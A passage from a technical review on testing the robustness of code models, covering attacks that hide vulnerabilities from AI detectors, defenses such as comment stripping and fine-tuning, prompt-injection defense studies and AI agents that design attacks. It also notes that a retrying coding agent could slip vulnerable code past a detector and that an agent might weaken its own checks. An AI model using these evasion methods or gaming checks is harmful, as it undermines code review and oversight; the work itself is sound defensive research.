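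Direct access to the target didn't always help. Strings optimized on the target did worse than transferred ones for comments and skipped blocks on CodeAstra, for macros on StarCoder2, and for comments and macros on Llama. The transferred attack had found better strings, so the search on the target must have missed them. Wang and colleagues found a similar result in code search, where code made to attack one model fooled another better than a direct attack did.

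A real attacker can try both sets of strings on every function, so a tester should too. Sun and colleagues report results for each set separately, so even StarCoder2's score of 9.61% is probably too high. That score also covers only one position for each edit. On CodeAstra, moving the comment raised the optimized string's success rate from 63.06% to 85.15%.

### Why GPT-5-mini's score is an upper bound

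GPT-5-mini still flagged 55.96% of the functions it had detected before the attack, a far higher share than any other model. But all the attack strings came from a Qwen model, because outsiders can't compute gradients for GPT-5-mini. The score therefore doesn't show how well GPT-5-mini would resist strings chosen for it.

Attacks optimized on the target model can be much more effective than attacks transferred from another model. CodeAstra kept 95% of its detections under transferred renaming, but only 15% when the renaming was optimized on CodeAstra itself. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B kept 73% against strings optimized on its 14-billion-parameter relative, and 7% against strings optimized on itself. However, StarCoder2's resistance to the full set of edits fell by less than three points, so GPT-5-mini might also keep most of its score against attacks aimed at it.

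Sun and colleagues tested whether the surrogate was too weak by attacking GPT-5-mini with renaming strings optimized on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Success rose only from 10.62% to 13.4%, and they conclude that GPT-5-mini's resistance is not an artifact of weak transfer. This is only limited evidence of robustness, because the stronger surrogate belongs to the same family as the weaker one, and strings tuned to either may exploit behavior that GPT-5-mini doesn't share.

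A tester could mount a stronger attack without gradients by querying GPT-5-mini to search for harmful names separately for each function, as MHM and ALERT do with smaller models. This search would take more queries than one that uses probabilities, because GPT-5-mini returns only a label.

The score also leaves out one effective kind of comment. When Sun and colleagues added a comment imitating the answer a detector gives for safe code, it worked 55% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. They put this attack outside their threat model because it exploits the answer format rather than the model's understanding of code. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of code understanding, but anyone who claims that a deployed detector withstands added comments has to count it.

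### Three defenses for detectors

The simplest defense that Sun and colleagues tested removes comments and preprocessor directives (the instructions that define macros and skipped blocks) before the model reads the code. This reduces the success rate of three of the five edits to zero, but the other two, renaming and dead branches, still work. On CodeAstra, optimized dead branches alone hide 97.51% of detections, so at most 2.5% could withstand both edits.

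The same defense might help StarCoder2 considerably, though it wasn't tested on that model. The remaining attacks are renaming, which succeeds 16.27% of the time, and dead branches, which succeed 32.86% of the time. Even if the two never succeeded on the same function, StarCoder2 would keep about 51% of its detections, compared with 9.61% without the defense. This assumes that both success rates stay the same once the comments are removed.

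Removing comments also changes the models' answers on unattacked code. Llama found 8.6% more vulnerable functions (1,685 instead of 1,552) and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B found 5.2% more, while CodeAstra's count hardly changed. The changes were mostly improvements. False alarms fell by 6.6 points for CodeAstra, 6.4 for GPT-4o and 1.4 for Qwen, and rose by less than two points for Llama and GPT-5-mini. Sun and colleagues treat this instability as a drawback, and it does show that comments influence the models' answers even though they have no effect on the program.

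A bigger concern is that the cleaning step can delete preprocessor blocks containing code that runs, and the detector then misses any vulnerability in them. Sun and colleagues don't report an adaptive test, which would check for such cases.

The next defense makes five copies of each function, randomly renames up to two identifiers in each, and returns the majority answer. Against renaming strings optimized on the undefended models, it lowered the attack's success rate from 43.49% to 34.57% on Llama, from 85.41% to 82.71% on CodeAstra, and from 16.27% to 14.63% on StarCoder2.

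Sun and colleagues conclude that the optimized names are robust to small random changes, but a simpler explanation is that the vote often leaves the harmful name unchanged. In a function with six identifiers, renaming two at random misses the harmful one in two thirds of the copies, so it survives in at least three of the five copies about 79% of the time. A vote like this would therefore stop only about a fifth of attacks, even if renaming the harmful identifier always removed its effect. ENBECOME is a much stronger version of the idea that changes about 90% of the identifiers in each of 100 copies, and these results provide little evidence about how well it works. The attack also did not have to account for the vote, and its success rates against the defense could rise if it did.

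### Fine-tuning a detector and attacking it again

For the strongest test of a defense in the study, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B on vulnerable functions, edited versions of them, and 500 safe functions. They then optimized new strings on the fine-tuned model instead of replaying the old ones:

| Edit | Success before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning, new strings |
|---|---|---|
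| Renaming | 43.49% | 89.56% |
| Comment | 42.01% | 0.16% |
| Skipped block | 99.03% | 0.00% |
| Unused macro | 65.46% | 16.91% |
| Dead branch | 86.66% | 68.20% |
| Any of the five | 99.87% | 96.12% |

After fine-tuning, three kinds of edit became much less effective, but renaming became twice as effective. Its success rate rose by 46 points, which chance is unlikely to explain, since the standard deviation across repeated runs before fine-tuning was about 11 points. An attacker can pick whichever edit works, so complete resistance, where no edit succeeds, rose only from 0.13% to 3.88%. The fine-tuned model also found fewer vulnerabilities in unedited code, 24.72% compared with 31.04% before. The share of all vulnerable functions still flagged under attack rose from about 0.04% to 1%.

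The near-zero rates for comments and skipped blocks may mean that fine-tuning worked, but they may also reflect a weak attack, because the gradient search was already unreliable for comments and macros on this model. Before fine-tuning, transferred strings beat optimized ones by 64.50% to 42.01% for comments and by 96.33% to 65.46% for macros. Sun and colleagues report no results for transferred strings against the fine-tuned model, though testing them would have taken little extra work.

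The model could also have learned a shortcut. All the edited functions in its training data were vulnerable, so it could resist the attack by treating any strange string as a sign of a vulnerability. A tester could check for this by adding the same strings to safe functions and counting the false alarms. If there were many, an attacker might get past the model with more natural text, and unusual comments from ordinary developers would trigger alarms. Including edited safe functions in the training data would remove the shortcut.

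### Recomputing the attack on code search

In the code search study by Wang and colleagues, the version of CodeT5+ fine-tuned for both robustness and ordinary search blocked most of an attack that reused earlier adversarial code, but little of the attack when it was rerun against the fine-tuned model. It did about as well against a second set of reused code, made to attack the search model OASIS, as against the first. That code raised similarity to the query by 22.25 points before the fine-tuning and by 4.42 points after it.

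The rerun attack still found many names that misled the defense, so the defense's resistance to code from two different models may not show that it had learned something general.

The code from the rerun attack also worked on other models. It raised similarity by 15.54 points on OASIS, 29.93 on Nomic-embed-code and 22.61 on Voyage-code-3, about 76% to 86% of the gains from attacking the original CodeT5+. The fine-tuned model probably learned to reject the kinds of adversarial code in its training data but still relied, like the other models, on names that resemble the query. If fine-tuning had left only weaknesses specific to that model, names chosen to exploit them should have transferred poorly.

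The version trained only for robustness withstood the rerun attack better but performed poorly at search. As described, the training used a set of adversarial code that wasn't regenerated as the model changed. Wang and colleagues didn't test rerunning the attack throughout training, which might give a better compromise between robustness and search performance.

They also used the transferred code against two undefended large models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro. Each model had to choose the function that matched a description, and the attacker altered two of the wrong candidates. Accuracy fell by 14 to 22 points across five programming languages.

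These drops in accuracy depended on a rule that new names must keep the style of the old ones. Without the rule, accuracy fell by only 2 to 6 points, although the attack on CodeT5+ became slightly stronger. The large models were less easily fooled by incoherent names, so the rule made the attack on them stronger, whereas restrictions normally weaken an attack. Testing with only the unrestricted attack would have made both models seem fairly robust.

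### When broken code counts as secure

Defenses for models that write code face a different problem, because a program may have no vulnerabilities only because it doesn't work. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) audits three such defenses. SVEN steers a model with a learned prefix, and SafeCoder fine-tunes one on examples of secure code. PromSec has GPT-3.5 Turbo write a program, repairs the program, and rewrites the prompt. It repeats these steps until an analyzer finds no vulnerabilities or the attempts run out.

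The original evaluations relied mainly on static analyzers, which search code for dangerous patterns without running it. A program that crashes on its first line may contain none of these patterns. In one example, PromSec had to write a function that reads data from a web request. The function it wrote failed immediately because it called a method that the request didn't have. The static analyzers CodeQL and Bandit both rated the function secure, as did GPT-4o acting as a judge.

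Tessa and colleagues therefore ran the programs against unit tests that check both function and security. They used Python tasks from CodeSecEval, a benchmark of secure programming, and two attacks on the prompts. One reversed the security advice in the comments, and the other rewrote the comments as informal questions from a beginner. The percentages are shares of all the programs each system should have produced:

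| Defense | CodeQL finds nothing, no attack | Doesn't run, no attack | Passes tests, no attack | Passes tests, reversed advice | Passes tests, informal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 37.0% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 60.0% | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

PromSec is the clearest example of a defense whose score is misleading. In its original test, reversing the security advice raised the score from 88% to 95%, and every other attack raised it too. On CodeSecEval, reversing the advice raised the share of programs that passed CodeQL to 99.4%, but the share that didn't run rose to 70.8%. PromSec runs until an analyzer reports nothing, so it favors code that passes the analyzer, even if that code is broken.

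The unit test results are a better measure than the study's headline figure, which Tessa and colleagues describe as the share of programs that pass every analyzer and the unit tests. Before any attack, SafeCoder's headline figure was 10.2%, but only 3.0% of its programs passed the unit tests. The share of programs that pass every check can't be larger than the share that pass one of them. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the headline figures are almost identical to those based on GPT-4o's verdicts alone, so the headline figures may not take the unit tests into account.

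The results also don't show that the defenses broke the code, because the audit didn't test undefended models on CodeSecEval and some of the underlying models are weak at programming. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the 2.7-billion-parameter model used with SVEN solved 14.0% of problems on the first try without the defense and 11.7% with it.

The attacks mostly reduced useful output instead of producing working but insecure programs. Under reversed advice, the share of programs that ran but failed the tests fell from 27.6% to 23.3% for SVEN and barely changed for SafeCoder and PromSec. With informal questions, SafeCoder produced no program more than half of the time, which makes it less useful but doesn't introduce a vulnerability.

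This test is stronger than the original ones because it uses unfamiliar prompts and requires the code to work, but it is not fully adaptive. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts according to fixed instructions, and nobody used the defended model's answers to find more effective ones. An adaptive attacker would generate many versions of each request and keep those that led to working, insecure code. Each version should also ask for the same thing as the original request, since a model that follows advice to skip a security check is partly doing what the user asked. The informal questions meet that condition better. In the original tests, they lowered the rate of secure code by 9 points for SVEN and 2.7 for SafeCoder.

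### Which models remain untested

Some larger models have been tested only with fixed edits. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-235B as vulnerability detectors without added defenses. Renaming and fake security checks misled them, but the study did not use a search to tailor the edits to a particular model.

Wu and colleagues found GPT-4o the most robust model, with an average relative change in accuracy of about 4.4%. In tests by Sun and colleagues, transferred strings hid 87% of the vulnerabilities that GPT-4o had found. The two groups used different versions of the model and different data, and the 4.4% is an average over edits, while the 87% counts the most effective edit on each function. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to treat a small loss under fixed edits as evidence of robustness against an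 attack that searches for effective edits.

These studies used freshly optimized edits against only two defended models, Llama3.1-8B and the 110-million-parameter CodeT5+. None tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, with or without an added defense. The companies that own those models have the weights, so they could run attacks optimized for each model. Sun and colleagues needed about 20 hours on one graphics processor to optimize each kind of edit against the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. A much larger model would take more computing time, but the search runs only once, and the resulting string can be reused in tests on thousands of functions.

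## How can a defense be tested so that its result is believable?

A test of a defense is believable if the tester tried hard to break the defense and can show that the same attacks work on a weak model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) compiled a checklist for such tests in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, mostly with image classifiers in mind. They warn readers not to follow it mechanically, because a useless defense could pass every item and some of the strongest known defenses don't pass them all. The steps below adapt their advice to code models.

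| Step | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the threat model | Changing the claim after seeing the results |
| 2. Check that edited programs compile and behave the same | Counting illegal edits as successes |
| 3. Rerun each attack on the defended model | Crediting the defense for resisting edits chosen to fool another model |
| 4. Adapt the attack to how the defense works | Searching for edits that the defense will catch or undo |
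| 5. Rescale the model's confidence | Mistaking saturation for robustness |
| 6. Add transferred and random attacks | Relying on one kind of search |
| 7. Raise the search budget until results level off | Stopping too early |
| 8. Score by the worst case per program | Overlooking programs that only some attacks break |

### Setting the rules

The threat model should specify which of the model's mistakes count as successful attacks, as well as the permitted edits and the edit budget k. An attacker usually gains by making vulnerable code look safe and rarely gains by making safe code look vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about malware.

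A believable test also assumes that the attacker knows how the defense works. A defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't discover it by querying the model. ENBECOME's random choices qualify because it makes new ones for every program. A fixed scheme for renaming variables wouldn't qualify if changing it meant retraining the model.

A tester can easily check that a renaming edit is legal by compiling both versions without debugging information and comparing the results, which are normally identical if only local variables have new names. One exception in C is a line like `assert(buffer)`, which stores the text of its condition, including the variable's name, in the compiled program. Inserting code can change the compiled program even if the edit is harmless, so the tester has to run both versions on the same inputs instead. Matching outputs make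 it likely that the edit was harmless but don't prove it.

Many functions in defect-detection datasets come without the rest of their project and can't compile alone, so the tester can check the editing tool on complete programs and then use it on these functions.

These checks should run during the attack's search. If the tester checks only the final program, an attack that ends on an illegal edit counts as a failure, even if the search skipped a legal edit that would have worked. This makes the defense look more robust than it is.

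### Building the attacks

The results of Wen and colleagues show why a tester should rerun each attack on the defended model instead of reusing programs from earlier attacks. Tramèr and colleagues give the most useful advice on adapting an attack. They first read each defense's paper and code for reasons it might fail. Then they attacked with nearly plain gradient descent and added complexity only when that failed. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those the defenses' designers had tried.

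They also require the search objective to be consistent, meaning that a higher score always indicates a stronger attack. A tester can check this by asking whether a program with the best possible score would count as a success. The objective of lowering confidence in the right answer fails this check if the model can abstain.

An attack also needs a control to show that it works. Carlini and colleagues suggest running it on a similar undefended model and on models the tester has deliberately broken. For code, an easy choice is the undefended model with its logits multiplied by 20. This makes the model overconfident but changes none of its predictions, so a sound attack should succeed equally often on both versions. If the attack does worse on the overconfident version, it needs the rescaling in step 5. For a randomized defense, the tester can fix the random choices and confirm that the attack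 then succeeds.

An undefended model with the same architecture and training data is a good source for transferred attacks. The tester should keep searching until that model is confident in its wrong answer. For random attacks, Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 tries per input. On the roughly 1,740 functions that a typical defect detector gets right, this takes about 16 hours at 300 model runs a second. They also recommend at least one attack that uses only the predicted label. Nearly identical attacks add little, so one gradient attack and MHM are a better pair than two versions of the same gradient attack.

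Carlini and colleagues also advise checking that doubling the number of steps doesn't raise an attack's success rate. But one attack's success rate can level off even when a different attack would find more failures. In *Stylized Adversarial Defense*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier that kept 80.7% accuracy under 20 steps of a standard gradient attack and 78.2% under 1,000 steps. The small drop suggests convergence, but a different attack lowered accuracy to 71.8% in only 100 steps. A tester should therefore keep testing until the combined worst-case score of all the attacks levels off.

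### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list several results that suggest a masked gradient, but caution that these may not describe every case. Each result can also have other causes, especially on code.

If random edits fool a defended model on programs where a gradient search fails, the search must have missed edits that work, because the gradient attacker has more information and could have tried the same ones. The defense may not be why the search missed them. Gradients are a rough guide to choosing new names even on undefended models, and the random attack may have had more queries or a larger pool of names. The tester should give both attacks the same candidate names and number of queries, and repeat the comparison on the undefended model. If random search does better there too, the gradient attack is weak even without the defense.

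*Keep It Real* (2025) tested image defenses that compress and reconstruct a picture before classifying it. One resisted attacks that computed gradients through the compressor, but its accuracy collapsed under attacks that did not use those gradients. Others, which reconstruct more realistic pictures, lost only a little accuracy under adaptive attacks. Against one of these, attacks using its true gradients were the most effective or nearly so, as a tester would expect if the defense were not masking gradients.

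Transferred edits shouldn't beat direct ones either, since a direct attacker can submit the transferred program too. When they do, the direct search has missed stronger edits, though again the defense may not be the cause. Transferred comment edits beat direct ones on CodeAstra, which had no added defense.

A success rate that doesn't improve with more steps is harder to interpret, because under step 7 the tester continues until the rate stops improving. If the rate rises and then levels off, the search may have found most of what it can. If it never rises, the search may be stuck, or the model may really be robust. Raising k provides another check. An attacker who may make five edits can make just one, so the true success rate can't fall as k grows. If the measured rate falls, the search is missing attacks that work.

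The last sign is high accuracy when the attacker is allowed to make almost any edit. For images, unlimited changes can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so accuracy should fall to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one classifier still had 16% accuracy under an attack that could change every pixel to any value. The study attributes this to gradient masking.

On code, high accuracy after many edits is not always suspicious, because the permitted edits can leave the evidence for the correct answer intact. A function with a buffer overflow still has one after a hundred renames, and a perfect detector would still find it. A model that replaces all variable names with one symbol would also keep its accuracy under unlimited renaming. High accuracy is suspicious only if the model depends on the features that the attacker is changing. In authorship attribution, for example,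 names are part of the evidence, so unlimited renaming should lower accuracy substantially.

A tester can still apply the image check to code by dropping the rules on edits for one diagnostic run. The search may then replace any token with any other, even if this removes the vulnerability or leaves nonsense. If the model uses its input, this search should change its answer. If it can't, the search probably doesn't work. Successes in this run don't count toward the score.

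A test without any of these warning signs can still overestimate robustness, because all the attacks may miss the same edits.

### Averages and worst cases

Suppose a defended model classifies all 100 programs in a test set correctly. A tester runs three attacks, and each breaks 30 programs. Averaging the attacks suggests a robust accuracy of 70%, and so does reporting only the strongest one. But the attacks mostly break different programs:

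| Number of attacks that break the program | Programs |
|---|---|
| None | 38 |
| One | 40 |
| Two | 16 |
| All three | 6 |

Together the attacks break 62 programs, so the worst case per program gives a robust accuracy of 38%. If r(a, x) is 1 when the model is still right after attack a on program x, and 0 otherwise, the two ways of scoring are:

strongest single attack = minimum over a of [ average over x of r(a, x) ]

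worst case per program = average over x of [ minimum over a of r(a, x) ]

The worst case depends on how much the sets of programs broken by each attack overlap, so it can't be calculated from the success rates alone. It would be 70% if all three attacks had broken the same 30 programs, but 10% if each had broken 30 different ones, for 90 in total.

Published averages can hide such a gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that an AI agent reads. Its six adaptive attacks succeeded 2.92% of the time on average, but the strongest succeeded 7.50% of the time. If all six used the same test cases, the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeded was at least 7.50% and at most 17.5%, the sum of the six rates. For image models, *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026)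 reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness.

### Adding a certificate

Attacks can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy, but certificates can provide a lower bound. Suppose 20 of the 100 programs have a valid certificate that no permitted edit changes the prediction. Robust accuracy is then between 20% and 38%. The attacks have settled 62 programs and the certificates 20, so the tester should spend any remaining search budget on the other 18.

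That range describes only these 100 programs. If they are a random sample from a larger collection, the 20% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points and the 38% has one of about 5.

The certificate has to cover the same edits as the attacks. A certificate for two renames provides no lower bound for five renames or for inserted dead code. The proof also has to match the defense, and ENBECOME's doesn't appear to. Certified programs are therefore worth attacking too. A successful attack would reveal a mistake in the proof, its implementation, or the check that the edit was legal. Talluri notes that the SoundnessBench benchmark revealed bugs in three established neural network verifiers.

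A wide gap between the two bounds is normal. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but in 2019 the estimated robustness of the best uncertified defenses was often orders of magnitude better than anyone could prove.

### Comparing defenses fairly

Adding attacks can lower a defense's worst-case score but never raise it, so a defense tested against ten attacks will tend to look worse than one tested against three. For a fair ranking, every defense should be tested against the same attacks with the same search budget. Each should also be tested against an adaptive attack designed for it, with no fixed budget, because the shared attacks may be poorly suited to some defenses.

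Adaptive attacks give the best upper bound on each defense's robust accuracy, but these bounds can't always rank the defenses. If attacks lower defense A's accuracy to 45% and defense B's to 38%, A may only have faced a less inventive attacker. If A also has a certified robust accuracy of 45% on the same programs, it is more robust than B, even if less effort went into attacking it.

Equal search budgets also require choosing whether to count queries or model runs. ENBECOME runs the code model 100 times per query, so a limit of 100,000 model runs would allow 1,000 queries against ENBECOME and 100,000 against an undefended model. That would give the defense an advantage just for being slow, so it's better to limit queries and accept the extra model runs.

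A limit on queries doesn't account for work that an attacker does in advance. *AutoPI* (2026) compares its own prompt injection attack, which needs no training, with two attacks that do:

| Attack | Trained in advance? | Success at first attempt | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CtH | Yes | 42.6% | 84.1% |
| PIMiner | Yes | 31.9% | 57.3% |
| AutoPI | No | 10.4% | 68.2% |

PIMiner succeeds three times as often as AutoPI on the first attempt, but AutoPI eventually succeeds more often. Comparison is also difficult with the reusable strings of Sun and colleagues, which take hours to optimize. A fair report lists this preparation time separately and plots success against the number of queries.

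Defenses being compared should also have similar accuracy on ordinary inputs, or the comparison should include the difference. In *APEX* (2026), which tests defenses for AI agents, one defense became more restrictive under adaptive attacks. It blocked more attacks, but the agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks.

If only the worst-case score matters, a tester can save computing time by running the fastest attack first and dropping the programs it breaks. Suppose 300 random edits per program, each taking one query, break half of the 1,740 functions. At 300 queries a second, the whole test then takes at most nine hours, including five more attacks on the other half at 2,000 queries per program for each attack. Checking for the warning signs requires a separate success rate for each attack, but the tester can measure these rates on a random sample of a few hundred programs.

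Human time may be the larger burden. According to Carlini and colleagues, the researchers who examined the ICLR 2018 defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them. Defenders can save others most of that work by releasing their code, the exact model they tested, and a short script that runs the whole defense.

### Can AI agents design the adaptive attack?

On *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of image defenses, AI agents broke far more of the simplified defenses than of those left in their original code. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 alone had a success rate of 79% on the simplified defenses and 30% on the others. They count a defense as broken if accuracy falls below half of its level without an attack. By this measure, a defense whose accuracy falls from 80% to 45% is unbroken, despite losing 35 percentage points.

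In the benchmark's first version, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of 51 original defense implementations to run and 22 to provide gradients. A one-step attack worked on 13, and the agent ultimately broke 11. Half of its 40 failures came before it had a working copy of the defense. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Defenders who test their own code wouldn't face this obstacle, and newer agents may handle it better.

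The agents cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defense in Carlini and colleagues' first experiments, so a defender can easily afford to add an agent's attack to the test, even if such attacks usually fail.

Later studies mostly concern language models. In *Claudini*, attack methods written by AI agents succeeded up to 80% of the time against one safety filter, compared with less than 50% for earlier automated methods. They succeeded 100% of the time against a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the earlier methods.

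*AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to adapt prompt injections to each defense. Five of the ten defenses it tested almost completely stopped a fixed attack, but the adapted attack got through four of those five. When *APEX* used AutoDojo in one of its settings, however, the adapted attacks succeeded hardly more often than the original ones. *APEX* left this result out of its main tests because the attack put too little pressure on the defense. Reporting the result with that warning would have been better, since leaving out weak attacks can hide how hard a tester tried.

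Automated attacks may still miss what people find. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes existing automated attacks on language models as slow, expensive and routinely worse than human experts. Some of the newer methods above may have narrowed that gap, but their evaluations compare them only with other automated methods, not with people.

None of these studies had agents attack a defended code model. Code is a promising domain for such attacks because software can verify every success by compiling the program, testing its behavior and running the defended model. The agent shouldn't be able to change those checks, because it might raise its score by weakening them.

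### When nobody is attacking

A common objection is that worst-case tests matter little for most code models because nobody is trying to fool them. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) observe in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* that the attacker in a threat model is hypothetical and may not resemble any real one. A tool that suggests function names mostly gets code from programmers who want good suggestions. For that tool, the few points of accuracy that Risse and Böhme's detectors lost under random edits would be a better guide than an attack success rate above 50%.

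Carlini and colleagues reply that worst-case tests also find rare failures that random tests miss. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. This is a good argument for worst-case testing when one failure could be disastrous. It is weaker for a tool that suggests names, where a rare mistake does little harm and the harmful edit may be one that no programmer would make. Users of such a tool might be better off without a defense that lowers ordinary accuracy.

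The objection also does not cover searches that nobody intends as attacks. If a coding agent submits its work to a vulnerability detector and rewrites whatever is rejected, some vulnerable code may eventually pass only because the detector misses the vulnerability. This process works much like a query attack, even though the agent was only trying to finish its task. A similar loop produced PromSec's broken but approved programs.

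The right test therefore depends on how the edits arise:

| Use | Source of the edits | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting names in an editor | Ordinary programming | Average accuracy under common and random edits |
| Scanning a trusted team's code | Ordinary programming | The same, plus whether the model recognizes fixed vulnerabilities |
| Checking code from an agent that retries | Repeated attempts to pass | A query attack with as many queries as the agent has retries |
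| Scanning strangers' code or ranking public code | People who may gain from errors | The full procedure, with adaptive attacks and worst-case scoring |

A model can also move from one row to another when its use changes. If a company builds a detector for its own team and later uses it to screen outside contributions, the earlier average-case results do not support the new use.
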